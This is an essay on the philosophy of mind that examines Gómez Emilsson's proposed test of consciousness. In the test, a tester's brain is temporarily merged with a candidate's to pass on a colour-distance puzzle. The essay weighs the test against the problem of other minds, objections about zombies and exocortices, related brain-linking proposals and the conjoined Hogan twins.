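# Phenomenal puzzles as a test of consciousness in another entity

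## The problem of other minds and the terms used to judge a test

The problem of other minds is the question of how one being can know that another has experiences. People know their own pains, moods and sensations directly, but have to infer those of others from behaviour, brain activity and similarity to themselves. Hardly anyone doubts this inference for healthy adults who are awake. Doubt is more common for newborn babies, patients who no longer respond after a brain injury, animals and machines. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues review the tests that researchers have proposed for such cases and judge most of them to be of limited use.

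In 2015 Andrés Gómez Emilsson proposed a different kind of test on his blog, Qualia Computing. A tester connects their brain to that of the candidate, the entity whose consciousness is in doubt. The tester passes on a puzzle about private experience and then disconnects. The candidate must then solve the puzzle, which Gómez Emilsson argues only a conscious being could do. Nobody can yet connect two adult brains like this, so for now the proposal can be assessed only by its reasoning.

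### Why other minds are a problem

Anita Avramides's *Other Minds* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) separates a thin form of the problem from a thick one. The thin problem arises in everyday life, when people hide or fake what they feel and observers sometimes guess wrong. The thick problem is that everyone else might be an automaton that moves and talks like a person but feels nothing. A test for consciousness falls somewhere between the two, because the tester assumes that other people have experiences and wants to know whether a particular candidate does.

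Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, thinks that minds raise a special difficulty, which some philosophers doubt. He concedes that a sceptic can raise similar doubts about any subject, for example by suggesting that the world began five minutes ago, complete with everyone's memories of a longer past. Minds differ from other subjects in how people come to know them. A. J. Ayer, whom Avramides quotes, compared knowledge of other minds with knowledge of history. A historian who missed a battle could have seen it if the timing had been different, but one person could not have been another. Ayer thought that even telepathy would not help, because someone who came to share another person's feelings would be having their own feelings, not observing the other person's. His remark is relevant to any test that works by joining brains.

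That leaves inference. John Stuart Mill gave the traditional version, the argument from analogy, in 1865. He reasoned that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and show the outward signs that he knew feelings caused in his own case. Critics objected that nobody can check the conclusion and that the argument generalises from a single case. Norman Malcolm rejected its starting point, denying that anybody learns what a feeling is by looking inward. Alec Hyslop later defended a more careful version based on the body's physical states. He argued that if a state causes pain in one person, the same kind of state should cause pain in another, because like causes have like effects.

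Other philosophers prefer an inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons account for what they do see. In the same way, the hypothesis that other people have minds explains their behaviour better than rivals such as the idea that God works them like puppets. Robert Pargetter, who argued along these lines, thought that the reasoning could extend even to animals whose behaviour is unlike ours. Andrew Melnyk replied that gross behaviour is too little evidence, and that the explanation tacitly relies on what each person knows in their own case. Hyslop remarked in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* that philosophy had no generally agreed solution.

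Both arguments weaken as the candidate becomes less like a human. The argument from analogy has little support when the candidate's body, brain and behaviour all differ from a human's. An inference to the best explanation has to rule out rival explanations. A machine might talk about its feelings because it has them, or because its makers built it to talk like a person. The ordinary grounds for believing in other minds are therefore weakest in the cases where people most want a test.

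### Experience, and what resembles it

Bayne and colleagues define the aim of such a test as finding out whether the target has subjective, qualitative experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. A person looking at a turquoise patch in a paint shop has this kind of experience, and most people assume the tin of paint does not. This report uses "consciousness" only in this sense, not to mean wakefulness, self-knowledge or good judgement.

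Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how turquoise looks, how a skunk smells, or how a pain feels. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* (revised in 2025), notes that some writers define the term more narrowly, for example by requiring qualia to be non-physical or impossible to put into words. Someone can deny that qualia exist in a narrower sense and still accept them in the broad sense, which is all that a puzzle about experience needs. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish reject even the broad sense, holding that experiences with felt qualities only seem to exist. If they are right, there are no such experiences for a test to detect.

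A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves as a conscious being does but has no experience. In the strict sense, set out in Robert Kirk's *Zombies* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), it is also an exact physical duplicate of a conscious being. Philosophers invented strict zombies to argue about physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. If such a duplicate is even possible, physicalism seems to be false.

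Strict zombies would also be undetectable by any test. The duplicate has the same brain, gives the same answers and stores the same memory traces as the original, so an experimenter would record the same results for both. Kirk concludes more generally that if qualia have no physical effects, nobody can establish for certain that anyone else has them. Some philosophers reject the idea of zombies for this reason. Others accept the conclusion because they think people really are ignorant of one another's minds.

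Gómez Emilsson uses "zombie" more loosely. His argument assumes physicalism, and physicalists generally hold that strict zombies cannot exist. The relevant zombie for him is therefore a candidate that has a different inner make-up and behaves as if it were conscious but feels nothing. A test might detect this kind of zombie, because the physical difference may affect what the candidate can do.

A candidate's abilities are first of all evidence of intelligence. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, discuss a thesis called conscious inessentialism, which holds that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness, even if human beings always do it consciously. The thesis therefore covers solving puzzles about experience, unless something about them makes them an exception. But it concerns only what is possible in principle. There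 could still be tasks that no actual creature or machine ever manages without experience, and such a task would be enough for a usable test.

The ability to report experience is also separate from having it. Patients who cannot speak or move may still be conscious, and the command-following test, one of those that Bayne and colleagues review, is designed to work without speech or movement. Researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and record the brain activity. If it looks like that of healthy people following the same instruction, the patient passes. Words without matching conduct, however, are poor evidence. Tye gives the example of large language models, programs that produce text, some of which can talk about accepting pain in exchange for a benefit. Agreed cases of pain involve actually making such a trade, as when someone holds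 on to a very hot plate because they are hungry. A test may therefore detect the ability to report, or cleverness, when its designers believe it detects experience.

### Precision, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose 200 candidates take a test, and an all-knowing observer can tell that 100 of them are conscious and 100 are not. Five of the conscious candidates pass, and all the other candidates fail.

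| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Not conscious | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All candidates | 5 | 195 | 200 |

Precision is the share of passing candidates that are conscious, here 5 out of 5, or 100%. Sensitivity, which Gómez Emilsson calls recall, is the share of conscious candidates that pass, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Specificity is the share of non-conscious candidates that fail, here 100 out of 100, or 100%.

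Precision and specificity are easy to confuse because false passes lower both, but one can fall much more than the other. If one non-conscious candidate had passed, specificity would have dropped only to 99%, while precision would have fallen to 5 out of 6, or about 83%. Unlike specificity, precision also depends on how many of the candidates were conscious.

In the example, a candidate picked at random has a 50% chance of being conscious. If we learn that it passed, the chance rises to 100%. If we learn that it failed, the chance falls only to just under 49%, because 95 of the 195 candidates that failed are conscious.

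The command-following test has such low sensitivity because conscious patients may not hear or understand the command. Bayne and colleagues conclude that a test with high specificity but low or unknown sensitivity does not justify declaring anyone unconscious. Many more conscious beings would fail a difficult puzzle about their own colour experience, including babies, many adults who would give up, and presumably every animal that cannot follow the question. Bayne and colleagues add that a test's specificity depends on the population being tested. Command following may be an excellent sign of consciousness in human patients but a bad one in some AI systems, which can follow commands for other reasons.

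Gómez Emilsson claims that his own test has much the same profile as the one shown in the table. He writes that nearly every entity that passes is conscious, but that failing does not guarantee that an entity lacks consciousness.

In logical terms, passing a test with perfect precision is a sufficient condition for consciousness but not a necessary one. X is sufficient for Y if whatever has X also has Y, and necessary for Y if whatever has Y also has X. Reciting a poem from memory is sufficient for having come across it, but not necessary, since most people who have read a poem could not recite it. Saying that solving a puzzle is sufficient for consciousness is equivalent to saying that consciousness is necessary for solving it. The second wording is more useful to a critic, who needs to find only one way a candidate could reach the answer without experience.

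### Criteria and evidence

A criterion of consciousness settles whether an entity is conscious, while evidence makes it more or less probable. In chess, checkmate is a criterion of having lost because the rules make it so, whereas a player's unhappy expression is evidence, and sometimes misleading. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a related distinction between criteria, which are part of how people use a word, and what he called symptoms, which support a hypothesis. Philosophers who followed him argued that behaviour is a criterion of mind in this sense, and that the argument from analogy rests on the mistaken assumption that behaviour is merely a symptom of something hidden.

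Crispin Wright and John McDowell disagreed about how firmly a criterion settles a question, as Avramides explains. For Wright, someone who sees Tom behave as if in pain, and knows of nothing that tells against it, can reasonably claim that Tom is in pain, though later discoveries may overturn the claim. McDowell thought this conceded too much to the sceptic. In his view, nothing can overturn a criterion once it is really satisfied, and if Tom was pretending, it only appeared to be satisfied. McDowell's sense is the stronger one, and the one that fits the word "settles", but real pain and pretence may look the same to an observer. A strict criterion therefore removes the doubt about whether a genuine pass shows consciousness, but someone still has to find out whether the pass was genuine.

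Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected that a criterion and an observed correlation are not the only options. Scientists detect particles that nobody can observe directly, and the simplicity and predictive success of their theory as a whole justify them in doing so. On this model, a pass could count in favour of consciousness without a rule of language or a record of past cases to link the two, provided that consciousness was part of the best overall explanation of how the candidate passed.

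Gómez Emilsson makes both firm and statistical claims. He describes the puzzle as one that only a conscious entity can solve, so a correct solution would establish that the solver is conscious. But his final claim is that the test has high precision, which is a statement about frequencies. To defend the first claim, he has to show what solving the puzzle requires. To check the second by counting, someone would have to fill in a table like the one above from real cases, which requires an independent way of telling which candidates are conscious. Bayne and colleagues point out that there is no such method, and the test would be unnecessary if there were.

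The questions are whether any puzzle can be solved only by a candidate that has experiences, what joining two brains adds to a correct answer, and how anyone could know that the candidates who pass are conscious.

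## The proposal that only a conscious being could solve the puzzle

Gómez Emilsson developed his test over several blog posts on Qualia Computing. *Phenomenal puzzles* presents the earliest version, with the puzzle, an answer sheet and a sketch of the procedure. An essay from March 2015 makes the philosophical case. It compares the problem of other minds to a wire puzzle, in which one piece looks locked until someone finds the moves that free it. *Beyond Turing*, from November 2016, reduces the procedure to eight steps.

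He reached the idea by ruling out simpler tests. A persuasive chatbot might fool a tester who relied on conversation. Joining the tester's brain to the candidate's seemed better to him, but the candidate's brain might only extend the tester's mind and have no experience of its own. He therefore wanted the candidate to do something by itself that it could not do without experience.

### A map of colours by felt difference

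Solving the puzzle means finding the axes of colour as people experience it, and a map on which equal distances stand for equal felt differences. The unit of distance is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change an observer can reliably detect. If someone repeatedly shifts a pale green towards blue by the smallest amount they can notice, and reaches a certain turquoise after ten steps, the two colours belong ten units apart on the map.

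The solver looks for a position for every colour such that the distance between any two is proportional to the number of just noticeable differences, or steps, between them. Suppose colour A is ten steps from B, and B is ten steps from C. If A is twenty steps from C, the three lie on a straight line. If A is about fourteen steps from C, the lines from B to the other two meet at a right angle, by Pythagoras's theorem. The counts also determine how many dimensions the map needs. For example, four colours that are each ten steps from all the others do not fit on a flat sheet, so the map needs a third dimension.

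Gómez Emilsson's answer sheet gives three axes: brightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, with the two colour axes at right angles. The marker compares the candidate's map with this scheme and allows for ordinary drawing errors. Gómez Emilsson likens the result to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly match the differences people see.

His colleague Quintin Frerichs (2019), in *Wada Test + Phenomenal Puzzles*, asks instead for the number of just noticeable differences between two particular colours. In his example, the person checking the answer changes a strange shade of cyan step by step into a mellow orange. A number is easier to mark than a drawing, and harder to know in advance than the three axes, which anyone who has read about colour vision could name from memory.

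According to the 2015 essay, solving the puzzle takes experience because the solver has to compare parts of an experience with one another, remember the result, and repeat this until the comparisons form a map. The map has to show how different the colours look. Measuring wavelengths would not be enough, because equal steps in wavelength do not look equally large. Gómez Emilsson thinks that a solver can find out how different the colours look only by having access to the felt quality of its own experience.

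He allows the candidate to use a computer, and Frerichs goes further by imagining an AI system that assembles the map from the counts the candidate reports. Arranging the colours therefore doesn't require experience. The candidate must still make a long series of small judgements about whether one patch looks different from another, and the proposal depends on those judgements being impossible without qualia.

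### Joining two brains and agreeing on colours

The phenomenal bridge is a hypothetical connection that turns two brains into one subject of experience and that the experimenters can later disconnect. Gómez Emilsson imagines something like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of a human brain. While connected, the tester and the candidate have what the earliest post calls a "fully unified sense of self", so the tester does not observe the candidate's experiences from outside.

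He thinks such a bridge is possible because he accepts physicalism. If a physical connection can unite the two halves of one brain in a single subject, he sees no reason why a similar connection could not unite two brains.

The merger is meant to solve a problem of communication. Two people may both call a lemon yellow and still be unable to compare how it looks to them. If the tester explained the puzzle in words, the candidate might attach those words to experiences different from the tester's.

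The merged subject can look at a yellow patch through both pairs of eyes and notice any difference between the two views, much as a person can compare the feeling in their two hands. Both brains store a memory of the comparison, so after the separation the tester and the candidate both know which experience "yellow" refers to.

A map of colour needs far more than one such agreement, and in 2016 Gómez Emilsson added a device he calls a qualia calibrator. It runs quickly through many combinations of qualia so that the merged subject can compare the two sides and build a shared vocabulary. Frerichs describes it as an eye exam at "hyper speed", in which a screen shows thousands of pairs of colours and the device records a match when both sides agree.

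Frerichs adds that the tester and the candidate need not have the same qualia, as long as there is a mapping between them. If a patch looks pure yellow to the tester and slightly orange to the candidate, the vocabulary can record the difference and each can translate the other's answers. But the mapping also has to preserve the distances that the puzzle asks about. A candidate that tells reds and greens apart less finely might count twenty steps from cyan to orange where the tester counts thirty, and its honest answer would then look wrong.

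More thorough calibration could reveal such differences, but it could also give away the answer. If the merged subject had already measured how far apart the colours are on each side, both brains would remember the measurements, and the candidate could look up the answer without making any new comparisons. The calibrator therefore has to match colours between the two sides without measuring the distances between colours within either side.

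### The eight steps of the 2016 protocol

- Step A: The tester reads the puzzle but has no time to solve it. The 2015 essay keeps the puzzle secret until just before the merger, so that nobody can prepare an answer. It also envisages a standard set of puzzles with known solving times, from which the tester takes one that needs longer than connecting the brains does.
- Step B: The tester and the candidate connect through the phenomenal bridge and become the merged subject. Calibration needs this state too, and Frerichs gives it a separate, earlier merger, before anyone has seen the puzzle.
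- Step C: The merged subject recalls the puzzle from the tester's memory and tells it to itself, pointing to examples in its own experience. This gives the words the same private reference on both sides and leaves a memory of the puzzle in the candidate's brain.
- Step D: The experimenters separate the two and sedate the tester, so that the tester cannot solve the puzzle. In 2015 Gómez Emilsson had suggested distraction, ideally with very little mental activity. Sedation is safer, because a distracted person may go on working at a problem without noticing.
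- Step E: The candidate tries to solve the puzzle alone. It may use a computer, for instance to produce exact colours, but not the internet. The earlier versions also control everything the candidate sees and hears, so that the solution cannot leak in.
- Step F: When the candidate reports that it has finished, the two brains reconnect.
- Step G: The merged subject tells itself the solution, which places a memory of it in the tester's brain.
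- Step H: The two separate again, and the tester tries to state the answer. If the tester can, Gómez Emilsson concludes that the candidate must have been conscious.

The final separation leaves the tester with an answer that they personally did not have before and can check against their own colour experience. Checking is quicker than solving because a tester who remembers that two colours are 23 steps apart has to count only once, while someone starting from nothing has to make every comparison the map requires.

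The 2015 essay describes a further check during the second merger. The merged subject searches for what Gómez Emilsson calls a memory thread, a record of how the candidate reached the solution. Finding one would be good evidence that the candidate did the work, but weaker evidence that it felt anything while working, because the merged subject experiences the record only after the brains have reconnected.

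Only the tester gains assurance that the other is conscious. According to the earliest post, the two have to swap roles if the candidate wants the same certainty about the tester.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The reasoning behind the protocol can be set out like this:

1. Anything that solves the puzzle does so by comparing and manipulating its own qualia.
2. The tester did not solve the puzzle.
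3. The candidate solved it while separated from the tester.
4. Therefore, the candidate was conscious while separated from the tester.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Premise 1 applies to every solver, and the candidate is a solver by premise 3. The candidate therefore had qualia at the time, and anything that has qualia is conscious.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion, but premise 2 still matters because nobody observes the candidate solving the puzzle. The tester only finds a correct answer in their own memory at step H, and has to work out whether it came from the candidate, the tester, the merged subject, outside help or luck.

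Most of the protocol is meant to rule out these other sources of a correct answer. Timing and sedation are meant to keep the tester from solving the puzzle. Gómez Emilsson would also give the puzzles to merged pairs beforehand, to learn how long a merged subject needs. Controlled stimuli guard against outside help, and precise answers make a lucky guess unlikely. If each answer is a whole number from 1 to 50, the chance of guessing one correctly is 1 in 50, and the chance of guessing five independent answers correctly is about 1 in 300 million. People who could build a phenomenal bridge could presumably take these precautions too.

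None of them would stop a candidate that works alone and reaches the right answer by a process that involves no experience. Only premise 1 excludes that possibility, so the argument depends mainly on that premise.

Premise 1 also depends on what "solve" means. If it means working out the answer by comparing one's own qualia, premise 1 is true by definition. But premise 3 then assumes what the test was supposed to establish, because the tester cannot tell from a correct answer how the candidate reached it. If "solve" means producing the right answer, the tester can confirm that the candidate did so, but premise 1 becomes a bold claim about every possible way of producing it. Gómez Emilsson has to defend this second version, because it is the only one under which the tester can learn something from the test.

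### Why experience might be needed

His general defence is evolutionary. On the About page of Qualia Computing, he rejects epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. He argues that natural selection can favour only what makes a difference to an organism, so it could not have put qualia to use if they did nothing. He thinks qualia are useful because of phenomenal binding, which unites many pieces of information in a single experience. For example, someone who looks at their hand sees a hand, not just a collection of shapes and colours.

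He had argued for the usefulness of binding a week before the 2015 essay, in Qualia Computing's *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* (2015). His evidence was that people process information less well when binding breaks down, as it does under high doses of ketamine or in simultagnosia, a condition in which people cannot take in several objects at once. Binding matters to the colour puzzle because a solver who compares two colours has to bring both into one experience.

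Even if all of this is right, it does not establish premise 1. Animals evolved to use wings for flight, but balloons fly without them. Similarly, experience may be how animals compare colours without being the only way to compare them. The cases of breakdown do not establish the premise either. Brain damage and ketamine disrupt the brain's processing as well as the unity of experience, so it is hard to tell which disruption causes the poorer performance.

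Gómez Emilsson's statements about binding vary in strength. In the post on binding, he treated its advantages over ordinary computers as hypothetical ("If such advantages exist") and proposed research to identify them. In a June 2015 comment on the About page, he wrote that a task he calls saliency-attention mapping can be solved "only through phenomenal binding". Qualia Computing's *7 Recent Videos*, a summary of later talks, claims only that bound experiences can speed up information processing. If experience only speeds up the work, a candidate without it could still reach the answer, but more slowly. A strict time limit might rule out such a candidate, but the experimenters would need to know how fast a process without experience could be.

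In a later essay, *Costs of Embodiment*, Gómez Emilsson argues that a computer can reproduce how a system's outputs depend on its inputs without reproducing what happens inside the system. This is one of his reasons for doubting that digital computers can have complex, unified experiences. But it creates a more direct difficulty for the proposal, because if a computer could do this for a person who solves colour puzzles, it would give that person's answers without the experience. He could reasonably reply that copying someone's colour judgements so exactly is possible in principle but extremely hard in practice. However, that would weaken premise 1 from a claim about what is possible to a claim about what is likely.

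### How much he claims for a pass

In the 2016 post, Gómez Emilsson goes further than the 2015 claim that nearly every candidate that passes is conscious. He writes that the test is guaranteed to produce no false positives, so no candidate without consciousness would ever pass. Yet in the same post he writes that a positive result is impossible, "or maybe just" extremely difficult, to explain unless the candidate is conscious.

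The guarantee of no false positives is inconsistent with the hedge that another explanation would be extremely difficult. If one is only extremely difficult, false positives may be rare, but they can't be ruled out. The 2015 wording is easier to reconcile with the hedge.

He also expects a single genuine pass to refute solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one. According to the summary of his later talk, the test should satisfy even strong sceptics. But he objects to conversation tests partly because characters in a dream could pass them, and a sleeper could also dream of the bridge, the sedation and the correct answer. In the 2015 essay he asks where the information could have come from if the candidate was a zombie. A determined solipsist could answer that it came from unnoticed activity in their own mind. The question is more persuasive to someone who already accepts that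 the candidate and the equipment are real.

The essay also concludes that a candidate that passes shares the "generalizable computational power of a sapient mind". A candidate that understands the puzzle, plans its comparisons and remembers the results has certainly shown more than good colour vision, but only on one kind of task, and it might do badly at others.

### What he concedes about candidates that fail

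Gómez Emilsson accepts that conscious candidates may fail his test, and wrote in 2015 that every protocol he knew of had the same weakness. The reason given in the 2016 post is that a candidate may be conscious but not clever enough to solve the puzzle. He therefore calls the test a start and says it is not a general test for qualia.

Frerichs restricts the test to pairs who can communicate and solve problems. He thinks it is not even conceivable at present to prove that animals without language or higher-order thought have qualia. A conscious candidate with intelligence and language could still fail. In his own version of the test, which uses the two halves of one brain, he compares the state of the half being tested to having taken a strong sedative and a drug that causes memory loss. Other conscious candidates might forget the puzzle after the separation or see colours in a way that does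 not match the tester's map.

Easier puzzles would let more conscious candidates pass, but they would also be easier to pass by guessing or using shortcuts. Gómez Emilsson said in 2015 that the protocol might have flaws and that he was open to refinements. He ended the essay by inviting readers to think of more puzzles. A puzzle about smells or musical pitch could give a colour-blind candidate a fair chance.

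## Whether joining two brains already answers the question

Gómez Emilsson designed the puzzle because he thinks connecting two brains would not be enough to show the tester that the candidate is conscious. Some writers have argued that it would be enough, or at least that it would let one person have another's experiences. If a connection were enough, the puzzle, the sedation and the second merger would all be unnecessary.

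### The case for a connection alone

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls his version "brain splicing", and the science writer John Horgan quotes his description of it in *A Modest Proposal for Solving the Solipsism Problem*. A surgeon replaces the tester's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with the candidate's. If the candidate was a zombie, the tester will have no visual experience after the operation. If the candidate was conscious, the tester will see again and the candidate will not.

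McGinn thinks the tester could even learn how colours looked to the candidate. If things that used to look red to the tester now look green, the candidate's colours were the reverse of the tester's. McGinn would extend the method to bats, reptiles and insects, and in principle to trees.

McGinn had once been much less hopeful. Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, quotes him as writing in 1999 that nobody could extend introspection or perception far enough to reach another person's consciousness. Hirstein disagreed and described a connection that leaves both brains in place.

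Hirstein's proposal depends on different parts of the brain doing different jobs. Perceptions of sights and sounds form mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back. Executive processes, which direct attention, make plans and interrupt habits, occur mainly in the prefrontal lobes. He thinks these processes also produce much of a person's sense of being someone who has the experiences. Bundles of nerve fibres already connect the two regions, so a surgeon could add branches to the bundles in the candidate's brain and run the branches to the tester's prefrontal lobes, matching each fibre to its nearest counterpart.

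The surgeon would also have to connect the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with the cortex in the way that binding requires. The two brains might need time to adjust, and one person's executive processes might have to be blocked at first so that they did not compete with the other's for control. The tester could then report that what the candidate calls red is actually green. Hirstein knew of no attempt to do this in humans or animals. He added that success in animals would not settle the philosophical question, because someone would still have to work out what the animals were experiencing.

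Hirstein and McGinn have different aims. Hirstein is answering the argument that conscious states cannot be physical because they are private and physical states are not. He starts with two normal people and assumes that both are conscious. Even if he is right that one could share the other's experience, a tester still would not know what to conclude about a candidate that might have no experience.

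He also denies that one person could have the whole of another's conscious state. In that case, he writes, "It would not be me knowing you but, rather, me becoming you." This objection would apply to the complete merger that Gómez Emilsson describes. While the bridge is connected, there is only the merged subject, with no separate tester to observe the candidate. Afterwards, the tester has to rely on memories of having been part of that subject.

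A looser connection would avoid this. On his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a link that lets one person feel another's experiences at the fringe of their own, as something distinct from themselves. Several scientists could connect to the same person, robot or even toaster and compare what they felt. He thinks that if they agreed, their observations would count as ordinary scientific evidence. Agreement would show that the effect was repeatable, but every observer brings a conscious brain to the connection, so they could all make the same mistake about what the other end is like when nobody is connected to it.

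### The exocortex objection

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) defines an exocortex as an artificial extension of the brain that works with it as seamlessly as the brain's own parts work with one another. The objection to relying on a connection to test for consciousness is that the candidate's brain might become an exocortex for the tester. It could enlarge the tester's consciousness during the merger but have no experience of its own before or afterwards.

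In Qualia Computing's *A solution to the problem of other minds* (2015), Gómez Emilsson compares joining two brains to a large hardware upgrade. The enlarged mind might have the impression that the other brain had been conscious all along, but that impression might be false. He credits this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who have both written about minds and AI, but quotes neither.

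Suppose that during the merger the tester sees through four eyes and seems to remember the candidate's childhood. We should expect this if the candidate has always been conscious, but also if the candidate's brain had stored records of its past without the candidate feeling anything, and the merged subject was the first to experience them. The tester's experience therefore doesn't show whether the candidate was conscious before the merger.

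McGinn noticed the same difficulty in brain splicing. The candidate's visual cortex might have had no experience in the candidate's own head and become conscious only in the tester's. He conceded that "we have no strict logical deduction here", but he thought it far more plausible that the tissue has the same causal powers in both places. He saw no reason why one head could make the tissue conscious if another head just like it could not. He proposed as a law that a brain part that is conscious in one subject will be conscious in any other, other things being equal.

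The reply is persuasive for two healthy adults, but hardly anyone doubts that such adults are conscious. It is weaker for a bat or an insect, whose brain differs from the tester's.

Even between humans, everything else may not be equal. Damage to the brainstem, which keeps the rest of the brain awake, can put a patient in a coma and leave the visual cortex intact. Connected to a healthy tester's brain, that cortex might work normally, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the patient had been having visual experiences. McGinn could answer that his law does not apply, because the patient's brainstem was damaged and the tester's was not. But then the tester would need to know in advance which differences between two brains matter for consciousness, and nobody knows that for an animal or a machine.

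Tissue can also change its function when its connections change. Sotala and Valpola describe experiments on young animals in which surgeons replaced the nerve fibres from the ears with fibres from the eyes. The part of the cortex that normally handles sound developed visual representations instead. They also report that adults who receive visual information through a device on the tongue feel a tickle at first and later something like sight. Sotala and Valpola infer that the structure of the incoming information, not the visual cortex itself, makes an experience visual. If so, a transplanted cortex might gradually adopt the tester's way of seeing colours, in which case the tester would learn little about how the candidate sees them.

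McGinn relies on introspection to detect the result, which causes a further problem in one of his own examples. He suggests that experimenters could replace the visual cortex with various materials to see which produce consciousness, and he allows that a silicon part might do the same work as the old tissue without producing any experience. But if that part sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, the tester would still say and remember that the operation had restored their sight, so the experimenters could not tell from the report whether the part produced experience.

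### What the puzzle adds

Gómez Emilsson's remedy is to disconnect the two brains and have the candidate solve a puzzle that requires experience. If the candidate's brain is conscious only as part of the merged subject, it should be unable to solve the puzzle alone, and the tester should find no answer after the second merger. If the candidate is conscious by itself, the tester may find one. The two explanations therefore predict different results, which they did not when the test was only a merger.

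The difference depends entirely on the premise that solving the puzzle requires experience, so the puzzle gives the tester no separate reply to the exocortex objection. It changes the question from whether a joined brain has experiences of its own to whether an unconscious brain could solve the puzzle.

The bridge also does not give the tester direct access to what the candidate felt while it was alone. Only that period is in question, and the tester was sedated for all of it.

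Some versions of the puzzle may not need a bridge. If the answer is the number of just noticeable differences between two colours, an experimenter could show the candidate those colours on a screen and ask for a count. The candidate would not have to know what the tester means by "cyan" or "orange". For someone who already accepted that only a conscious being could count the steps, a correct count would be evidence of consciousness without any surgery. It would not assure them that the tester and the candidate see the colours alike.

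### Other ways the answer could reach the tester

Sedation largely addresses the worry that the tester solved the puzzle without noticing, but a sedated brain is still partly active, and the protocol does not specify how deep the sedation should be.

Sedation also does not cover the two mergers, when the tester's brain is active. The timing control is meant for these periods, but it requires reliable solving times, and an unusually quick pair could solve the puzzle faster than those times predict.

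Two additions would make the source of the answer much clearer. First, the experimenters could run the procedure with both the tester and the candidate sedated. If the tester still ended up with the answer, it must have come from somewhere other than the candidate's work. Second, the experimenters could ask the candidate to write the answer down before the brains reconnect. A correct number written then could not have come from the second merger or the sedated tester.

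Neither measure would show what the candidate took away from the first merger. Gómez Emilsson does not explain how the bridge could pass on the puzzle without passing on anything else the tester knows about colour. Sotala and Valpola expect that neither mind could access the other's knowledge after a separation, so any transfer would have to happen during the merger. They also think people might one day copy memories from one mind to another.

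A candidate could therefore leave with years of the tester's colour memories. It might use them to estimate the distance between cyan and orange without making any comparisons of its own. The timing control does not help, because the tester may have had the relevant memories long before seeing the puzzle. Experimenters could choose colours that the tester has rarely seen, but the tester's memories of similar colours might still be enough for a good estimate.

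The first merger might make the candidate conscious. In the 2015 essay, Gómez Emilsson calls the effect of joining one conscious experience to another "a big unknown". Hirstein expects connected brains to adjust to each other, and an adjustment might last after the bridge is removed. If the merger started a process that continued in the candidate's brain, the candidate would be conscious while it solved the puzzle, as the argument concludes, but the tester would be wrong to infer that it had been conscious before the merger. This matters if a family wants to know what an unresponsive patient has been experiencing, or a farmer wants to know what animals feel when they aren't connected to a human.

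The candidate could try a different puzzle before the first merger. Passing it would be evidence that the candidate had not needed the merger to become conscious. But it would have to receive that puzzle in words or pictures, and the bridge was supposed to make those unnecessary.

The memory thread that the merged subject looks for may also be unreliable. People can have vivid memories of things that never happened, and a newly merged subject would have to make sense of two sets of records. It might turn a bare list of results into a memory of having looked at colours and compared them. The feeling of having done the work would then be poor evidence that the candidate felt anything, even if the answer was correct.

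### Whether the whole trial could be a dream

Qualia Computing objects to conversation tests because dream characters could pass them, and the same objection applies to the puzzle test. Sedation and timing would not rule this out, because the sedative and the clock would be part of the dream.

McGinn argues that brain splicing avoids this kind of doubt. He agrees that splicing a table into one's brain would not prove that tables are real, because one might be dreaming or hallucinating. But he thinks minds are different, because people know their own experiences directly, and splicing would let them know another person's experiences in the same way.

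But through introspection, the tester could learn only what they are experiencing now. To conclude anything about somebody else, the tester must believe that there was another person, that a surgeon removed part of that person's brain, and that this part is now in the tester's head. The tester learns all of this through the senses and other people's testimony, so someone who doubts that tables exist can doubt it in the same way.

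The dreamer's answer could still be correct. If it was, and the dreamer had never worked it out before, some process in the sleeping brain must have found it. Frerichs suggests that the test could help establish whether dream characters, or the different identities of someone with dissociative identity disorder, are separate consciousnesses. But it is hard to see how anyone would separate them, because a dream character depends on the same brain as the dreamer, and nobody knows how to sedate one and leave the other awake.

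A pass therefore could not refute solipsism. Qualia Computing's description of a later talk makes the more defensible claim that a tester can "gain confidence" that others are independently conscious.

### Twins with connected brains

No surgeon has built a phenomenal bridge, but a few people are born with connected brains. The best known are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head. Brain images show a bundle of fibres between their thalami. When the twins were four, Hirstein reported in *Mindmelding*, an Oxford University Press blog post, that one would laugh at a television programme only the other could see.

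Mehr News' *افسانه دو قلوهایی که از میان چشم یکدیگر میبینند*, an Iranian report based on a Popular Science article, describes observations of the twins by Douglas Cochrane, a neurosurgeon in Vancouver. He found that each girl's brain registered signals from the other's field of view, and thought it very likely that one could see what the other saw. He also regarded them as two very different children with separate personalities.

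Other details come from the twins and their family. Sebo writes in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* that the twins report seeing through each other's eyes and thinking each other's thoughts. Each twin can move three limbs, which for one are a leg and both arms and for the other an arm and both legs, and the two can change between moving limbs jointly and individually. Their grandmother said that one would sometimes sit in silence with the other and then tell her aloud to stop thinking something. The novelist Peter Watts adds in Rifters' *HemiHive, in Hiding* that the twins call this "talking in our heads". He also quotes one of their neurologists, who said in 2013 that the twins had not yet shown whether they shared thoughts as well as sensations.

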